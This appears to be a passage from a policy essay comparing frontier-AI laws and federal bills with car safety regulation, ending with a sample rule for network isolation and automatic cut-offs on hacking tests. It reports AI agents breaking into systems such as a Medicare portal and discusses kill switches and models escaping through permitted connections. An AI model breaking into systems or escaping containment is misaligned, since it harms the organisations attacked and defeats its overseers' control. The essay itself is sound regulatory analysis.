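New York's RAISE Act covers the same ten matters from 1 January 2027 but requires more detail. The governor signed its final amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's bill, *AN ACT to amend the general business law* (2026), raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and lets a state office require developers to report or publish more. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must give the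 company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but it doesn't have to show that the model is safe.

The EU's AI Act is stricter on paper. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, to assess and reduce the risks, and to protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, to decide in advance what level of risk they would accept, and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. Here too the developer proposes the standard it must meet, although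 the Commission can dispute it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers were already publishing such frameworks. California therefore turned existing practice into law, much as Haddon's agency did in 1967. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a consensus on this approach is emerging.

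Reaching a threshold usually obliges the company to add safeguards, not to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would help a novice make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Under its own policy, it added filters to block such help and tightened the security of the model's weights before releasing it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a model with "High" ability. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI's Astra model has since reached that level in cybersecurity.

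The same version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased. OpenAI is candid about competition here, but the clause shows the limit of a law that holds companies to their own promises. If one developer lowers its standard, the others have a reason to follow, and SB 53 only requires them to explain why.

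### The federal bills

Congress has passed no comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
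|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Terms of release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval first | Government safety standards, with tests before internal use as well as release |
| Status | Revised bill from Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Introduced by Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |

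The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it with Trahan on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grew with the developer's size. Under that version, the regulator would have licensed the independent verifiers, and each violation could have cost up to $1 million a day, according to Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). It would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

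The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November and draft text on 2 December, which Targeted News Service carried. Schiff introduced his bill the next day. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Unlike the other bills, the SAFE draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast the abilities of companies' models grow, or the resources that go into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let it ban fully automated AI research. Officials could set and revise the limits case by case, which would avoid some of the trouble Lorica had in defining a pause. But they would still have to choose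 a number, and nobody has evidence on what rate of growth is safe.

Most of the SAFE draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. In 1966 Congress gave Haddon's agency 144 days to issue standards. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem, and it is a serious one given how fast AI is advancing. But CAISI would have to write most of its standards, whereas Haddon's staff could copy existing ones.

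### Switching a model off

A design rule requires a product to have a particular feature, so whoever writes one needs evidence that the feature works. Congress wrote one for cars in 1991, when it made airbags compulsory. The closest AI equivalent is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). In the Haddon matrix, this measure belongs in the cell for the model during the event. It is almost certainly practicable, since OpenAI already has such a control for its research runs.

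The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This resembles NHTSA's power to order recalls, which the courts let it use once more than a trivial number of parts had failed. In the Haddon matrix, the shutdown power applies to the model in the event and post-event rows. Lawmakers can draft such a power without knowing how a model will fail, because officials need the evidence only later, when they have to justify an order.

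The wording determines how much evidence the official needs. Jacobs describes the SAFE draft's emergency power as covering models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That is close to the "imminent" test in Anthropic's draft bill, which would be hard for a regulator to meet without the developer's logs. The SAFE draft partly solves this by putting evaluators inside the companies, but the emergency power would start almost at once and most other measures 18 months later. During that time, officials might not know when they should use the power to stop a model.

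The European Commission can already require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. These powers would have little effect on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Liability

Courts can hold a company liable for a failure that no lawmaker foresaw, because they judge after the harm. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a head-on crash drove a steering column into the driver's head. A federal appeals court held that General Motors had a duty to take reasonable care to design its cars for crashes, since crashes were foreseeable. The SAFE draft would make AI developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, the group that car safety standards neglected longest.

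Liability directly affects the host's post-event cell by compensating victims. It can also affect earlier cells if developers take more care to avoid paying. Both effects require victims to know what happened to them. A company may also be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had considered a broader version. Their draft combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, and would have overridden state AI laws. A duty of care is easy to write, but judges would have to decide what a careful developer does, and they would probably look to what other developers do. If the whole industry runs hacking tests without live monitoring, a court may find the practice reasonable.

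### Approval before release

American car law has no real precedent for approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own cars and NHTSA checks some of them afterwards, whereas European authorities approve each type of car before it goes on sale. The MONITOR Act would introduce something like the European system for AI models, and would mainly apply to the model's pre-event cell in the Haddon matrix.

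A legislature can require approval for new models before anyone has a good test, but officials then have to decide case by case. The Trump administration already reviews new models under Executive Order 14409, through a process that is voluntary in principle. Five Democratic senators complained in Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) that the administration's standards for judging a model's risk to national security were opaque. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps amount to licensing in practice, although an executive order of 2 June disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing". Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the current approach. That would at least give companies a legal decision to challenge, but whether the decisions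 improved would depend on the tests behind them.

Approval before release also does not cover internal models, such as the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. This is a good reason to prefer the SAFE draft's tests, which take place before internal use.

### Performance standards

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) helps explain why performance standards are so hard to write for AI. It divides regulation into laws, standards, assessment procedures, measuring tools and certification. It points out that the EU's AI Act may require an assessment of whether a high-risk system is fair without specifying the methods or benchmarks to use.

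The steering column standard had all five layers. The 1966 Act was the law, and Standard 203 set the limit on force. The Society of Automotive Engineers had published the procedure for striking a wheel with a dummy torso before the Act passed. The torso was the measuring tool, and manufacturers certified the result. With AI, the law has mostly come first, and legislators are relying on someone to fill in the lower layers.

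Those layers may take years to fill in for the model's own behaviour, because evaluations still lack an agreed threshold of harm. Engineers could fill them in now for barriers such as network isolation, which an inspector can check directly. A performance standard covers whichever cell of the Haddon matrix its test measures, so the first standards are more likely to concern the machines around a model than the model itself.

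### The rules for driverless cars

NHTSA already writes rules for AI that drives cars. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would ask the public and the industry to help it identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that he wants to finish before President Trump's term ends. He wants standards objective enough that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies.

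The effort followed mishaps with self-driving cars. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and other companies' cars had also got in the way of emergency crews. The recall addressed the construction-zone problem well before any standard could.

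NHTSA could have written some of these requirements before any robotaxi carried a passenger. Human drivers already have to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing, so NHTSA could have set a track test with a bus and a pass mark without waiting for a recorded failure. General-purpose models do too many things for a complete list of competencies, but people already have rules for some of those things. Breaking into a company's computers is illegal for a person, so a regulator does not need incident data to decide that an AI agent should not do it, but does need a test to check whether an agent will.

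NHTSA is also removing rules written for human drivers. In June it proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal operated by hand or foot in vehicles that no human will ever drive. These vehicles would still have to stop as well as before. Morrison described this as keeping the performance requirements while removing "the design-restricting elements", and he is considering the same for mirrors. A week earlier, he had said the agency would "absolutely" consider ending any steering wheel requirement, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). He later explained that the standards never required a steering wheel and only refer to it indirectly.

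Until it changes a rule, NHTSA can grant exemptions from it. In 2020 it exempted Nuro's small delivery vehicle, which carries no people, from requirements such as mirrors. The exemption lasted two years, covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year, and required Nuro to report on how the vehicles performed. AI lawmakers could copy this arrangement by letting a developer with a safer alternative to a required feature use it on a limited scale, in return for giving the regulator evidence of how it performs.

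A design rule for AI can become outdated when the technology changes, just as a requirement for a brake pedal makes no sense once a computer is driving, though a required stopping distance still does. The Kill Switch Act largely avoids this problem because it requires the ability to shut a system down without specifying how. Adding a time limit for the shutdown would make it a performance standard.

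### Which cells have binding rules

The table covers harmful actions by AI agents, such as break-ins. "Binding" means a law specific to AI applies in California or the EU, or will apply in New York from January. The sorting is an inference from those laws.

| Cell | Measure | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-event, host | Secure the host's own systems | None specific to AI, though cybersecurity rules bind some hosts, such as power companies |
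| Pre-event, model | Assess dangerous abilities and add safeguards | Binding, but the developer largely sets the pass mark |
| Pre-event, technical environment | Protect model weights; isolate test machines | Binding for weights, voluntary for isolation |
| Pre-event, social environment | Publish a safety plan; protect whistleblowers | Binding |
| Event, host | Detect and cut off an intrusion | None specific to AI |
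| Event, model | Block harmful actions and halt the run | Voluntary; Congress has a bill on halting |
| Event, technical environment | Remove malicious software from shared platforms | Voluntary |
| Event, social environment | Put someone on duty with the power to stop a run | Voluntary |
| Post-event, host | Tell the victims and help them recover | None specific to AI |
| Post-event, model | Withdraw or correct the model | Binding in the EU if the Commission requires it |
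| Post-event, technical environment | Keep complete records and search them | Binding in the EU for serious incidents, otherwise voluntary |
| Post-event, social environment | Report to the government | Binding for the gravest incidents |

A voluntary measure can become binding in California if a large developer promises it in its framework. The binding entries cover less than they appear to, because the state laws deal with catastrophic risk, and none of the 2026 break-ins came near the thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

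The event row has no binding duties except one for companies that offer companion chatbots. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required these companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. Many of the first car standards were in the event row, including those on steering columns, door latches and seat belts, but AI law has so far concentrated on plans before the event and reports after it. Developers do address the event row voluntarily. Sidhu and colleagues, for example, describe filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs during use.

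The host column is the emptiest. Reports under SB 53 go to a state office, which keeps them confidential. The law does not require a developer whose model breaks into an organisation's systems to tell that organisation, so it would not prevent a delay like the one after the Medicare breach.

### A sample standard

Isolating test machines is a good place to start, because it would have prevented the Claude break-ins and an inspector can check it. The draft below is an illustration, not an existing proposal.

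- Scope: any test of whether a frontier model can break into computer systems, if its safeguards against hacking are off and the test doesn't need the open internet. The developer is responsible even if a contractor runs the machines.
- Requirement: the test machines may connect only to systems on a written list. If any other connection opens, the run must stop automatically.
- Test: before each series of runs, an independent inspector with full control of a test machine tries to reach an outside server by every available route. During a dummy run, the inspector then opens a forbidden connection 60 times, without warning.
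- Pass mark: no attempt reaches the outside server, and the run stops within 60 seconds all 60 times.
- Review: the rule expires on 1 January 2029 unless the regulator has published the inspection results and renewed it.

The time limit is looser than the 35 seconds OpenAI reports, so other developers should be able to meet it. By the 3/*n* rule, a cut-off that passes all sixty trials could still fail up to 5 percent of the time, but the trials take about an hour, so a regulator could demand more. The antilock rule for trucks suggests that inspectors should spend a few months trying the standard on real test systems before it becomes binding, to find out whether the cut-off often fails or stops legitimate work.

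A very capable model might still escape through a flaw in a permitted connection, so the list of permitted connections should be short. The standard also would not have stopped the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, because its task needed the internet. A rule for such agents would have to limit what they do online, and the regulator would first need a test that predicts what an agent will do there.
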